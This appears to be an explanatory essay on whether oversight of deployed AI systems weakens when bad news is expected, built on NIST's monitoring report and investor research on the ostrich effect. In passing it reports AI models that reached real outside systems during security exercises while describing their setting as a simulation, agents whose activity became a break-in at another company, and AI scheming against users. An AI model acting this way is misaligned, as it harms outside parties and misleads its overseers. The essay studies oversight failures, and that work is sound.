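# Does monitoring of deployed AI systems slacken precisely when problems are likely?

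## What would it mean for monitoring to slacken when problems are likely?

Monitoring a deployed AI system means collecting and examining data on how the system behaves once people are using it. The developer, the company that builds the system, usually tests it before release. But those tests take place in controlled settings, and an AI model can respond differently to the same request on two occasions, so some failures appear only in use. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, such as a bank that runs a customer-service chatbot. The developer and deployer may be the same company.

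Companies that monitor deployed AI systems have good reasons to find out when something goes wrong, and some reasons to prefer not to. Psychologists and economists have found that people often stop looking at information when they expect it to be bad. An AI company that behaved the same way would watch its systems least closely when watching could help most, and its records would look reassuring because it had looked less. Nobody has yet directly measured whether any AI company does this. The answer also depends on what counts as slackening, since several different failures can leave the same gap in the records.

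### What there is to watch, and who holds it

The broadest official survey of the subject comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report also known by its number, AI 800-4, drew on 87 papers and on three workshops with more than 250 participants. They count any kind of measurement as monitoring, provided the system is already in at least partial working use, and they sort it into six categories:

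- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended or its performance has drifted.
- Operations: whether the service stays up across the machines it runs on.
- Human factors: how people and the system interact, including the quality of what users get.
- Security: attacks, misuse, and deceptive behaviour by the system itself.
- Compliance: whether the system keeps to laws, standards and guidelines.
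- Large-scale impacts: wider effects on human wellbeing.

A company can monitor one kind of misuse closely and another barely at all. One workshop participant said that many organisations do not check whether people are adapting their models to produce child sexual abuse material, although such adaptation would clearly breach terms of service.

Incident data spans all six. It consists of records of harms, near misses, malfunctions, complaints and alerts linked to an AI system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes how providers gather much of it in layers. Automatic filters screen requests and answers. Slower, more thorough classifiers then check the flagged exchanges, and other monitors search accumulated logs at intervals. People separate false alarms from real incidents and decide how serious each one is. The automatic layers miss a lot.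 In one analysis of generative AI cloud services that the paper cites, humans rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents, so a company that kept every classifier running but stopped reading its complaints would miss a large share of its incidents.

No single party holds all of this information. Suppose the bank's chatbot runs on an outside developer's model. The developer may hold the text of the conversations, a cloud provider the server logs, and the bank the complaints and the account records that show whether a customer lost money. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a developer learns how others use its model only if the deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from customers, and reports back. Privacy law and confidentiality promises to business customers can prevent companies from sharing activity logs. Employers cannot see some use at all, because staff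 put work questions to AI services through personal accounts.

According to NIST, it is still an open question who should examine the data and how often. Workshop participants asked whether checks should follow a fixed schedule or respond to events. Without a schedule, no check can be called late, and a company can let its attention lapse without breaking any of its own rules.

One measure of attention is review coverage, the share of alerts, logs or scheduled checks that a person or an automated system examines. Coverage can be well short of complete even at the leading developers. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of AI incidents, recounts a case at OpenAI in which a monitor covered 20% of samples during a model's training and caught a problem six weeks after it arose. Although this case concerns training, a monitor with partial coverage can also miss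 problems in deployment.

### Where scrutiny can fail

People outside the company will hear that an AI system has misbehaved only if somebody collects the data, looks at it, interprets it and tells others, and scrutiny can fail at each of these steps.

Collection fails when no record is made or the record is not kept. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that many developers keep logs only briefly or not at all, which leaves investigators with little evidence. Even when a record exists, looking fails if no person or program opens it, as with the four-fifths of samples that OpenAI's monitor did not cover.

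Slackening is harder to identify in interpretation, because the people involved have looked at the evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described incidents in which its models had reached real outside systems during security exercises as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It based this partly on the models' written reasoning, which described their environment as a simulation. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that by September Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. The models' actions were not in dispute at either date. As for telling others, an internal team at OpenAI noticed problematic behaviour by AI agents in late May 2026, but the warning did not prompt an adequate response before those agents' activity grew into a break-in at another company in July.

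Strictly speaking, monitoring slackens only when people fail to collect data or fail to look at it. Someone who misreads a warning or does nothing about it was still monitoring. The distinction matters in practice because a law that obliges companies to report the incidents they know about does little to address incidents that nobody recorded.

To slacken, monitoring must also become less intense. A developer that deletes all its logs after a day, every day, has weak monitoring, but its monitoring does not slacken. Monitoring is state-dependent if its intensity varies with how good or bad people at the company expect the results to be, and the claim at issue is that intensity falls as the expected results get worse. These people may be wrong, and a system can be at its most dangerous when everyone involved thinks it is fine.

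### Avoiding information

Economists have a fairly exact definition of the behaviour that would make the claim true. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of research in economics and psychology, calls avoidance "active" when a person knows that the information is available and either has free access to it or would decline it even if it were free. In the review's example, someone who knows that their bank account is nearly empty may choose not to check the balance, though checking is free and the number might help them decide what to spend.

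The second condition is hard to apply to a company. Reading logs takes staff and computing power, and participants in the NIST workshops said that organisations may avoid monitoring because it is expensive. Under the economists' definition, that counts as avoidance only if the company would still decline to look if looking were free. Golman and colleagues point out that people can also use cost to justify, to themselves or to others, a refusal that has other motives, and it is hard to tell from outside whether cost is the real reason. Real avoidance is therefore most likely where looking would take little money or effort, as when staff ignore an alert already on the screen, nobody opens a finished summary, or the company switches off a log that costs almost nothing to store.

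Their review also covers behavior that isn't slackened monitoring in the strict sense, including biased interpretation and convenient forgetting, which both begin after a person has received the news. Under their broad definition, a company that reads every complaint and explains each one away is avoiding information, even though it still reviews all of them.

### Rival explanations

Suppose a deployer's chatbot starts to show signs of trouble, such as a cluster of odd complaints. Four hypotheses make different predictions about what happens to monitoring next, and a fifth explanation can account for some of the same patterns.

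The ostrich effect is the tendency to pay less attention to information after signs that it will be bad. *The ostrich effect* (Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, 2009) models this with an investor who learns without effort how the stock market has done, then chooses when to look up the value of a personal portfolio. In the model, definite knowledge has a stronger emotional effect than suspicion, whether the news is good or bad. Under plausible assumptions, the investor looks promptly when the market is up and delays when it is down or the signs are ambiguous, but always learns the news eventually. Studies of how often investors log in to their accounts test this prediction, and Karlsson and colleagues suggest that it extends to executives deciding whether to investigate warning signs about a deal. For an AI company, the complaint count on a dashboard would correspond to the market index, and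 the transcripts behind it to the portfolio. Even a delay in reading them would be harmful, because the system would keep running in the meantime.

In strategic non-monitoring, a company declines to measure because a recorded bad result would bring penalties, liability or new duties, whether or not anyone would find the result uncomfortable. Golman and colleagues treat such motives, including plausible deniability, as separate from emotional ones. They take an example from the social scientist Steve Rayner, about a programme to reduce pollution in Chesapeake Bay on the US east coast. A computer model of the bay showed steady improvement, while water samples showed no discernible change. Little money or attention went to field measurements that could have confirmed the failure, and the model's output became the benchmark of success. A developer that pointed to good scores from pre-release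 tests while leaving its usage logs unread would be doing much the same. This hypothesis predicts that a company will record less after bad signs, but only of the things that carry consequences. Engineers might keep looking informally but stop writing down what they find.

Organisation theorists have long expected monitoring to increase when problems are likely. In the behavioural theory of the firm, performance below a target prompts a search for solutions, called problemistic search. Keil, Posen and Workiewicz (2023), in *Aspirations, Beliefs and a New Idea*, say that this account has dominated the empirical literature, although it is one of two that its founding school proposed. On this account, the cluster of complaints would lead people to check the logs.

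Complacency is a decline in scrutiny after a long run of good results. It makes monitoring weakest when nothing seems to be wrong, and a bad sign should end it. The closest support comes from two ideas in safety science that Lemieux and Abouzeid apply to AI. Barry Turner described disasters that incubate while warnings accumulate unrecognised, and Jens Rasmussen described organisations that drift towards the edge of safe performance under pressure to be efficient. Neither is quite the same thing. Lemieux and Abouzeid also cite Diane Vaughan's finding that organisations come to treat anomalies as normal, but this is even less similar because it concerns people who saw the anomalies and misjudged them.

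Complacency and problemistic search both imply more monitoring after bad news than after good news, so both count against the claim that monitoring slackens when problems are likely. The common complaint that a company "got complacent" before an accident is, if anything, evidence against the ostrich effect.

Monitoring can also slacken because reviewers are overloaded. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the volume of alerts is becoming a burden on the people who check them, and the NIST report cites a similar worry that human reviewers cannot keep up with the speed and complexity of AI systems. If a team can check 400 alerts a day and 500 arrive, it covers 80% of them. If a fault raises the number to 4,000, coverage drops to 10%, even though the team is working as hard as before. Golman and colleagues would not call this avoidance, since attention is scarce and giving it to one thing leaves less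 for others.

| Explanation | After signs of trouble | After a long run of good results |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrich effect | Less looking, or later looking, even where no penalty is at stake | More looking |
| Strategic non-monitoring | Less recording of whatever brings penalties or duties | Recording continues, since good results are safe to hold |
| Problemistic search | More looking | Routine looking |
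| Complacency | Scrutiny recovers | Least looking |
| Overload | Same effort, lower review coverage | Same effort, higher review coverage |

Coverage figures can be very misleading on their own. If the manager in the example doubles the team, so that it checks 800 of the 4,000 alerts, coverage is 20%, a quarter of its old level, even though twice as many people are checking alerts. Coverage can also improve while the company sees less, because raising the threshold at which its software issues an alert leaves fewer alerts to check. Telling the explanations apart would require the number of items examined, the number that came in, and a record of when the company changed its settings. More than one explanation may hold within a single company. For example, engineers may be searching the logs while the legal department asks them to put less in writing.

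Almost none of that data is public. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of publicly posted reports of AI systems appearing to scheme against their users, concludes that such behaviour is almost certainly more common than the reports suggest, and that nobody can tell by how much without developers' internal monitoring data. Lemieux and Abouzeid used only incidents that someone had noticed and disclosed, with no uneventful cases for comparison. The NIST report has more on motives. Its participants described a "lack of incentives to report incidents", and the literature it reviews mentions legal exposure as a reason for withholding information. These are reasons a company might prefer not to know about problems or not to disclose them, but they do not show that any company's attention dropped after a warning. The better evidence on that point comes from people and organisations outside AI.

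## Do investors look away when they expect bad news?

The best evidence on this question comes from investors, because brokerage and pension firms record every login. Logging in is free and takes a minute, so expense and time can hardly explain why someone doesn't do it. Researchers can compare logins with stock prices to see whether people look less after the market falls. In most of the data they do, though the effect is modest, and one group of very active investors did nearly the opposite.

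### Where the term came from

The ostrich effect did not originally refer to looking. Galai and Sade (2006), in *The "ostrich effect" and the relationship between the liquidity and the yields*, compared two equally risky Israeli investments: government treasury bills, which are easy to sell, and bank deposits, which tie up the saver's money. Savers normally want a higher return for tying money up, yet the treasury bills paid more, and the gap was wider in uncertain times. Taxes, risk and transaction costs could not account for it. Galai and Sade suggested that the explanation lay in information. News about the value of easily traded assets arrives constantly, while a deposit spares its owner the bad days, and savers seemed willing to give up some return for that "bliss of ignorance". The name comes from the belief that ostriches deal with danger by pretending it isn't there. (They don't.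 A threatened hen on her nest presses her neck flat to the ground.)

Savers who choose deposits for this reason prefer less news, whether it is good or bad. Karlsson and colleagues used the term for avoidance that follows signs of bad news, and only their meaning describes state-dependent monitoring.

### Why someone might decline a free look

In standard economics, nobody has a reason to refuse free information, since at worst it is useless. Karlsson and colleagues reach a different result by assuming that people care directly about what they know. In their model, an investor sees market news and uses it to estimate her own return. She can look up the exact figure immediately for free, or wait until a later date, when she will learn it anyway. Looking early changes how she feels in three ways.

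The first is the impact effect, which means that an investor feels news more strongly when she knows it for certain than when she only suspects it. Looking multiplies whatever she feels on the first date by 1 + α, where α measures this extra strength.

Looking also updates her reference point, the level of wealth against which she judges gains and losses. If she looks, she gets used to her new wealth at once and the second date brings no further surprise. If she doesn't look, she adjusts to only part of the change she estimates, and she feels the remaining share, θ (between 0 and 1), on the second date.

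The last effect is on risk aversion. Losses hurt an investor more than equal gains please her, so uncertainty about what she will find is itself unpleasant. How unpleasant depends on where she stands relative to her reference point, and looking changes when she faces that uncertainty.

If we ignore risk aversion for now and call the return she estimates from the market news p, looking gives her a total feeling of (1 + α)p. Waiting gives her p on the first date and θp on the second, so looking gives her (α − θ)p more than waiting. If α is larger than θ, she does better by looking when p is positive and waiting when p is negative.

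Suppose the market news suggests that an investor's portfolio is down £1,000, and count every £100 as one unit of feeling. Let α be 0.5 and θ be 0.2. If she looks, she feels −15 now and nothing later. If she waits, she feels −10 now and −2 later, for a total of −12. She is three units better off waiting, even though looking is free. If the news had suggested a gain of £1,000, looking would have given her 15 and waiting 12, so she would have looked. The result depends on the numbers, however. If α were only 0.1, looking at the loss would give her −11 and waiting −12, so she would look.

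Risk aversion gives investors another reason to avoid ambiguous news. Suppose the market is flat, an investor's own holdings are equally likely to be up or down by £400, and losses hurt her twice as much as gains please her. If a £400 gain feels like +4 and a £400 loss feels like −8, the average is −2. Looking now would magnify that to −3, so she waits.

The model also includes the value of any trades that an early look would make possible. In the example, the investor would look at her loss if doing so let her make a trade worth more than three units to her. Karlsson and colleagues therefore expected fewer people to check after bad news, but did not expect everyone to stop.

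The investor in the model interprets the market news correctly and predicts her own feelings accurately. If real people misjudge how bad the news will feel, they may look too little or too much even by their own standards. Avoidance can also become more painful over time, because someone who doesn't look during a long decline keeps comparing each new estimate of her wealth with a level she no longer has, and is disappointed each time. Karlsson and colleagues infer that people who give little weight to the future should be the most likely to look away.

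### What the login records show

Karlsson and colleagues tested the prediction on two sets of daily data on how often investors checked their accounts. One came from Sweden's public pension system, in which citizens choose how to invest part of their contributions, and ran from January 2002 to October 2004. The other covered customers of Vanguard, a large American investment company, from January 2006 to June 2008. The researchers compared each day's stock index with its average over the previous four days. When this difference was one percentage point higher, about 120 to 140 more Swedes looked up their accounts without trading, just over 1% of the usual number. Vanguard had 18,000 to 23,000 more logins, or about 5%, for the same increase.

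The Swedish result was statistically weaker in one of the two main analyses, and daily totals allow other explanations. For example, newspapers might write more about the stock market when it is rising, which would remind people to check. Daily totals also don't show whether a few people changed their habits a lot or many changed them slightly.

*Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) dealt with both problems by following individual Vanguard retirement accounts through 2007 and 2008. It focused on 100,000 randomly chosen customers who received no paper statements, so that logins captured most of their attention to their money. The typical customer logged in on 36 days in two years and traded on one. There were 9.5% fewer logins on the day after a fall in the Dow Jones index than after other days. Falls over the previous week and month also reduced logins. The pattern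 remained after controlling for the number of front-page stories about the market in two national newspapers, so press coverage does not explain it.

Customers also logged in less when they had reason to expect turbulence. The VIX measures how sharply investors expect the US stock market to move in the near future, and a ten-point rise went with about 4% fewer logins. That fits the flat-market example above, in which uncertainty alone made waiting attractive.

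The most convincing check uses weekend logins. A person who logs in on Saturday and again on Sunday can't learn anything new about prices the second time, because the market is closed. More people did this after a good week than after a bad one.

After the market fell by more than about 3% in one day, however, logins rose again, mostly because of a few days in the financial crisis of late 2008. Even customers who looked away after smaller falls logged in more. They may have been wondering whether to trade, or they may just have been curious about a major news event.

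Men, older customers and those with larger balances were more likely to look away, while customers who held more bonds and fewer stocks were less likely to. Among customers who owned no stocks and showed a clear pattern, two-thirds logged in more after the stock market fell. Treasury bonds rose during the 2008 crash, so a falling stock market may have been good news for these customers. They may also have enjoyed comparing themselves with people who owned stocks. The information was about equally useful to customers with and without stocks, so feelings probably drove the difference.

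Most accounts had too few logins to classify their owners with confidence. Sicherman and colleagues found a statistically clear pattern in 13,862 of the 100,000, and 79% of these logged in less after falls. The remaining 21%, about 2,900 people, logged in more. Chance would produce somewhat over 2,000 apparent cases in each direction, so many of the 2,900 may be flukes. Chance can't account for the nearly 11,000 who logged in less.

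Customers' tendency to look away was moderately stable from year to year. The strength of a customer's ostrich effect in 2007 correlated at 0.39 with its strength in 2008, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The correlation between customers' ranks was only 0.17, which suggests that a minority with extreme habits accounts for much of the stability. Someone who looked away one year was more likely to do so the next, but an employer could not use this to identify people who consistently look away.

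### Looking away from news they already have

When the market falls, an investor doesn't know exactly how her portfolio has done until she looks. She might avoid checking because she doesn't want to find out, or because she already has a good idea and doesn't want to dwell on it. Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues tried to separate these motives in *Attention Utility* (2025). The title is their term for the pleasure or pain of attending to something, whether or not one learns anything from it.

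The study used records from Barclays Stockbroking, a British online broker, for 2012 to 2016. The broker's customers held about five stocks on average, so each stock mattered, and many people would have known how their latest purchase was doing before they logged in. In the five trading days after a purchase, customers were about five percentage points more likely to log in if the new stock had risen the day before than if it hadn't. Part of this gap arose because customers logged in more the better the stock had done, and a smaller part reflected the market as a whole and the customers' other stocks. After the researchers allowed for all of these and for differences between customers, a rise of any size still added 1.5 percentage points, or about 3% of the usual login rate. On weekends and public holidays, customers who had already looked once were about 5% more likely to look again if the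 stock had gained before the market closed.

After a recently purchased stock fell, some customers avoided logging in to their accounts, which made them less likely to buy or sell any other stock. This difference in trading vanished once the researchers accounted for whether customers had logged in.

A customer may know roughly that a stock is up without knowing by how much, so logins can't fully separate paying attention to a stock's performance from learning about it. The researchers therefore ran three online experiments. In each, they emailed investors a description of how a stock they owned had performed over six months and invited them to take a paid survey about it.

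In the first experiment, with 1,753 British investors, the email gave the stock's performance in full and the survey paid £1. About 26% of people whose stock had lost value took the survey, compared with 31% of those whose stock had gained. Since the survey contained no new information about the stock, people with losses had no news to avoid, and some of them apparently gave up the £1 to avoid thinking about the loss.

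In the second experiment, doubling the payment to £2 raised participation by about 3 percentage points, while having a winning stock raised it by nearly 5. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues conclude that a winning stock motivated people more than doubling the payment did, but each estimate has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the experiment doesn't establish which effect is larger.

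In the third experiment, with 3,945 American investors, half of the emails omitted the exact figures and promised to reveal them in the survey. If people valued learning the figures, the promise should have attracted more of them, but it made no detectable difference. Anyone curious could look up the share price in seconds, though, which weakens this evidence. The experiment also only partly supported the main finding. People whose stock had beaten the S&P 500 index were 7 points more likely to take the survey, but a gain in the stock's own value raised participation by a statistically insignificant 1.4 points.

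Together, the login records and the experiments are good evidence that people avoid attending to bad news they already have. The evidence that learning plays no role is much weaker. The first finding matters more for a company because it means that delivering a warning does not guarantee that anyone will think about it. A manager can know roughly what an emailed alert contains and still leave it unopened.

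### Investors who checked more after losses

In *The Meerkat Effect*, Gherzi, Egan and colleagues (2014) compared the logins of 617 Barclays Wealth Management customers from 2004 to 2009 with the daily movements of the British stock market. They expected an "ostrich effect", in which investors check their accounts less after losses. Logins rose after gains, as expected, but they also rose after losses. The researchers compared these investors to meerkats, which stand up and look around when something happens.

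Logins rose less when the market fell than when it rose. A 1% rise in the market went with an estimated 6% more logins than a flat day, and a 1% fall with about 2% more. Excluding days on which a customer traded, the figure for a 1% fall dropped below half a percent. After a bad week, logins without trades declined, as the ostrich effect would predict. But the response to daily falls also appeared at weekends, when nobody could trade, so customers weren't checking only to buy and sell.

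Investors who scored high on questions measuring neuroticism, a tendency to worry, increased their logins more steeply after daily falls than calmer investors did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of bad news simply made people look away. Some people may find waiting worse than knowing. Gherzi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose a stronger electric shock to spend less time dreading it. This resembles the case in Karlsson and colleagues' model where α is smaller than θ and the investor prefers to get the bad news over with.

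The two teams disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Gherzi and colleagues asked whether people check more as a fall gets larger, starting from a flat day. Sicherman and colleagues asked whether people check less after a down day than after an up day. Both can be true of the same investors, as when checking rises 6% in response to gains and 2% in response to losses. Duane Seppi, who worked on both Vanguard studies, suggested that a general alertness to any movement could be hiding an ostrich effect. Gherzi and colleagues accept this possibility but maintain that substantial differences remain.

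The investors were also different. Those at Barclays Wealth Management logged in on 37% of trading days, while Gherzi and colleagues calculated that the daily rate in the earlier data was about 2% at Vanguard and 0.2% in Sweden. Pension savers can put off bad news for months because they have little to do about it, while an active trader may need to make a decision that day. But active trading can't be the whole explanation, because the Barclays Stockbroking customers also picked their own stocks and logged in on a fifth of all days, and they still looked less after losses. Gherzi and colleagues' small, self-selected sample probably matters too. They invited 19,251 customers, and only about 3% completed the survey.

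Investors therefore do show the ostrich effect on average, and the much larger samples support it. But not all investors show it, and the evidence is less independent than the number of studies suggests, because the economist George Loewenstein co-authored all three studies that found it. Outside those studies, Gherzi and colleagues also describe a laboratory experiment by Brown and Kagel whose results are much closer to problemistic search than to the ostrich effect. Most participants with a falling stock looked up how the alternatives had done, while only a minority with a rising stock did.

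### From investors to companies

An investor who ignores her account for a month puts mainly herself at risk, and she may not end up worse off. Individual investors tend to sell after prices drop and return too late for the recovery, and people who haven't logged in can't sell in a panic. In Sicherman and colleagues' data, those who looked away after falls also tended to trade less in falling markets. In a Carnegie Mellon University press release, Loewenstein described staying logged out as a way to limit the pain "while taking beneficial risks". The benefit is plausible but unproven, because the study did not measure whether investors who looked away earned more.

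Seeing less can sometimes help. Andries, Bonelli and Sraer (2025), in *Financial Advisors and Investors' Bias*, studied a brokerage firm that in 2018 stopped showing its advisers which of a client's holdings were in profit or at a loss. Investors tend to sell their winners and hold on to their losers, and this bias shrank among the clients who relied most on advice. But the firm hid both gains and losses permanently, so nobody there was choosing to look less because the news was bad.

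The argument that investors can reasonably ignore bad news mostly fails for a company with a faulty AI system. A share price does not fall further because one small investor ignores it, but a chatbot that gives customers wrong account balances will keep doing so until somebody notices. The company has duties to the customers who bear the loss, whereas an investor managing her own savings has no such duty to anyone. A company could also overreact, for example by withdrawing a useful system over a random cluster of complaints. It still needs to read the complaints, but it can guard against overreacting by deciding carefully how to respond.

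The model also gives a reason to expect more avoidance when other people bear the harm. The investor in the example would look only if looking was worth more than three units to her. A product manager facing the same choice would wait if an early look at the transcripts was worth only two units to the manager, even if it would spare customers 100 units of harm. Penalties or professional pride could make looking worth more to the manager, but legal exposure can also give a company a reason not to know.

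Any ostrich effect at a company has to come from its employees, who won't all feel the same about bad news. The Vanguard customers without stocks did not look away when the stock market fell. By analogy, the person who argued for releasing an AI system is likely to be slower to open a file of complaints about it than an auditor with no stake in the decision. Engineers who watch a system daily and can fix it may behave more like the meerkats, and executives who receive a monthly summary more like pension savers. These are guesses from the investor data, and nobody has tested them at an AI company.

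The severity of the problem should also matter. Investors started looking again during the 2008 crash, when the bad news was impossible to miss. If people at AI companies behave similarly, everyone would check the logs after a public scandal, and avoidance would do its harm earlier, while the signs were still mild or ambiguous and the fault was easy to fix.

How much a drop of about 10% in looking matters depends on how many people are supposed to look. Suppose a single reviewer normally opens a given report 60% of the time, and bad signs cut this to 54%. The chance that nobody opens it rises from 40% to 46%. With five such reviewers who decide independently, it rises only from about 1% to 2%. But colleagues who launched a product together are unlikely to decide independently, because the same bad news threatens all of them. A manager who would rather not know can also decide that nobody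 needs to check.

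## Do managers and boards look away too?

Unlike an investor whose shares are falling, a manager who receives a report of bad news is expected to read it as part of her job, may be able to fix the problem, and may face blame from her boss. Theories about organisations make conflicting predictions about what she will do. Researchers have rarely recorded which reports managers open, so the evidence on managers is much more limited than the evidence on investors, which comes from login records.

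### Three theories about bad results

Most research in this area starts from an idea Richard Cyert and James March proposed in 1963, that organisations search more after missing a target. They called this problemistic search. In the account Henrich Greve later developed, managers base the target on their own organisation's past results and on those of similar organisations. While results stay above the target, people see little reason to investigate.

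Anand, Sharma and Kohli (2016), in *How Organizational Performance Influences Managerial Search?*, cite studies of airlines, railways and hospitals that improved after failures. But they note that such studies mostly measured the failure and the later improvement, and assumed that managers had searched for causes in between. An airline that has fewer accidents after a crash may have studied its records or just flown more cautiously.

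Problemistic search also begins only once somebody accepts that there is a problem. The ostrich effect would operate earlier, when a manager has to open the complaints file to find out whether a problem exists. Both could happen at the same company, which would be slow to discover a fault and then work hard to fix it.

The theory of threat rigidity predicts nearly the opposite of problemistic search. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that threatened people take in less information from fewer sources, leave decisions to fewer and more senior colleagues, and fall back on what they already know how to do. Amabile and Conti (1999), in a study of a company that was cutting jobs, explain that a threat is an outside event that people expect to harm their vital interests. Staw and colleagues built the theory from older research, including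 experiments on stress, and collected no new data. The theory has remained popular, but DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, found that researchers often strayed from its assumptions and still need to clarify which threats make people rigid.

A threatened AI team can narrow its monitoring while spending more hours on it. After a run of odd complaints, for example, it might rerun its usual tests every day and never read the complaints.

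Managers can also see poor results and judge them acceptable. Alexander Jordan and Pino Audia argued in 2012 that people who want to think well of themselves do this by switching to a different measure, lowering the target or comparing themselves with someone worse, which they called self-enhancement. Audia, Brion and Greve tested the last of these in an experiment reported in *Self-Assessment, Self-Enhancement, and the Choice of Comparison Organizations for Evaluating Organizational Performance* (2015). Participants in a self-enhancing frame of mind were more likely than those trying to assess performance accurately to choose weaker and less similar organisations for comparison. Similarly, a developer whose chatbot gives more wrong answers than it did last month could point to a rival's chatbot that gives even more.

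A manager who protects their self-image by deciding that performance is acceptable has no reason to investigate further. Self-enhancement can therefore prevent problemistic search, the search for solutions that poor performance usually triggers.

### How denial can spread through a team

All three theories treat the organisation more or less as one mind or a collection of similar ones. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) models how one person's response to bad news changes the responses of the people around her. In this model, colleagues who ignore a danger can make it worse for everyone, and the worse it is, the less anyone wants to think about it.

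Suppose a large team is launching a product, and each member can either keep pushing it or stop. Pushing takes 1 unit of effort. If everyone pushes, each member gains 10 units if the product is sound and loses 10 if it is faulty. A fifth of this gain or loss depends on the member's own choice, and the rest on what her colleagues do. Everyone initially thinks the product has an 80% chance of being sound. Members also feel gains and losses in advance, at a quarter of their full strength.

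Then clear evidence arrives that the product is faulty. Each member can accept the evidence and stop, or put it out of her mind and carry on.

If she and her colleagues all accept the evidence, nobody pushes the product and she ends up with 0. If she alone dismisses it, she spends 1 unit on effort, gets 2.5 from looking forward to a gain of 10, and later loses 2 because she pushed the product. Her total is −0.5, so she does better to accept the evidence.

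Now suppose that her colleagues dismiss the evidence. If she accepts it, she knows she will lose 8 units because of them. She feels −2 in dread and −8 when the loss arrives, for a total of −10. If she joins them in denial, she still loses 1 through effort and eventually another 10, but she has some hope in the meantime. In a team that always dismisses bad news, she can't learn anything about the product from her own optimism, so she relies on the original 80% odds and expects a gain of 6. Looking forward to that gain is worth 1.5, which brings her total to −9.5, slightly better than if she accepts the evidence.

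Everyone on the team faces the same choice, so either realism or denial can sustain itself. When the product is faulty, each member of a realist team ends up with 0 and each member of a team in denial with −9.5, although the people and the evidence are identical. Bénabou calls the second outcome "Mutually Assured Delusion". Nobody in the model copies anyone else, fears disapproval or has private information that others might want to act on.

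The result reverses if pushing a disappointing product still helps the team. Bénabou's example is a bank whose staff issue ordinary mortgages in a mild recession. The loans remain profitable, so one employee's excessive optimism makes the bad news easier for colleagues to bear, and they have less reason to deny it. Denial spreads in companies like Enron or Lehman Brothers, where carrying on makes the eventual losses larger.

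According to the model, organisations are most at risk of denial when they use new, complex technologies that usually pay well but have a small chance of disaster, and when their members can't easily leave. An AI developer whose staff hold much of their wealth in its shares would fit both descriptions. Denial also tends to spread from leaders to subordinates, because a leader's mistakes affect subordinates more than theirs affect the leader.

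Very bad news can end denial, as the 2008 crash did for many investors. In the model, this happens when people have enough control over their own outcomes. When their outcomes depend heavily on their colleagues' choices, worse news can instead push a previously realistic team into denial.

In the main version of Bénabou's model, people have already received the bad news. He also analyses a variant in which they first decide whether to find out. If colleagues who stay uninformed expose everyone to more risk, ignorance becomes contagious in the same way.

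When Bénabou's paper appeared, no one had formally studied such behaviour at the level of a firm. He relied on case studies and official inquiries, which can't show how often companies with similar habits avoid disaster because most of them examined organisations that had already failed. A comparison from the financial crisis is more informative. Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the boom than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, and they were slower to sell when prices fell. They probably wouldn't have risked their own money this way if they had privately known that a crash was coming.

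### Testing whether avoidance is contagious

Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025), in *Heads in the Sand*, tested the variant in which people avoid information beforehand. They brought 465 volunteers to a laboratory at the University of Nottingham in 17 groups of about 27. Everyone wore headphones, and a lottery would decide whether the whole group heard a series of human screams at the end of the session. Each participant chose whether to learn the result immediately ("Now") or at the end ("Later").

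Neither choice cost any money. But each person who chose Now lowered the volume of any screams for the whole group by 2 points, on a scale that went up to 100. Choosing Later therefore left any screams slightly louder for everyone.

The researchers told some groups that 80% of people in an earlier session had chosen Later, and told the others that 20% had. They also explained that similar behaviour would make the volume about 90 in the first case and about 61 in the second. Participants who were told 80% predicted, on average, that 59% of their group would avoid the information, and 33% avoided it themselves. Those who were told 20% predicted an average of 37%, and 24% avoided it themselves.

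To check whether participants were just copying what they thought was normal, the researchers asked how happy they would be if they chose Now and learned that the screams were coming, and how happy if they learned that they weren't. Those who expected many others to avoid the information thought the bad news would feel worse, but the two conditions did not differ in how people expected to feel about good news. Conformity should have made choosing Now less attractive whatever the result, so the findings fit Bénabou's explanation better.

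The averages hide large differences between people. The researchers also asked each participant what she would do for every possible number of avoiders in her group. About 42% would always look, and just under 9% never would. Another 40% or so said it depended on the others. Half of these would avoid the information if enough others did, as Bénabou predicted, and half would look if enough others avoided it. The second pattern makes sense for someone who already feels hopeless without knowing the result, because bad news would hardly make her feel worse and good news would be a great relief.

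This mixture affects how far avoidance can spread. Sonderegger and colleagues simulated groups made up only of people who follow others into avoidance, then replaced some members with people who never look. Replacing 10% of members raised the typical share of avoiders from zero to 22%, and replacing 20% raised it to 100%. But only about a fifth of the laboratory participants were followers of this kind, so avoidance would spread to everyone only in a much more uniform group.

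The experiment is good evidence that some people look less when they expect worse news, even though their ignorance harms others, but it is much weaker evidence of how many managers would do the same. Two-thirds of participants still chose to look in the worse condition, even though they could reduce the volume by only 2 points. Someone who could switch off a faulty chatbot would have a far better reason to look. But no participant had caused the screams, while a manager may be reading about her own mistake, which might make her less willing to look.

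### What managers and boards did

Anand and colleagues had data similar to login records for managers at seven American hospitals, all owned by one corporation, over 49 months. Managers at each hospital used the same computer system to analyse contracts, compare costs with insurers' payments and work out how to improve performance. The researchers measured how many special reports managers generated each month (the average was 280) and how much computing the reports took. They checked whether use of the system rose or fell in the months after daily revenue from patients declined.

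Use increased at only two of the hospitals, both with a sustained fall in overall income. The increase came about two months after revenue dropped at the hospital in faster decline, and about six months after at the other. The remaining five hospitals showed no clear response in either direction. These records therefore show no sign of an ostrich effect, but problemistic search appeared only when the whole hospital was in financial trouble.

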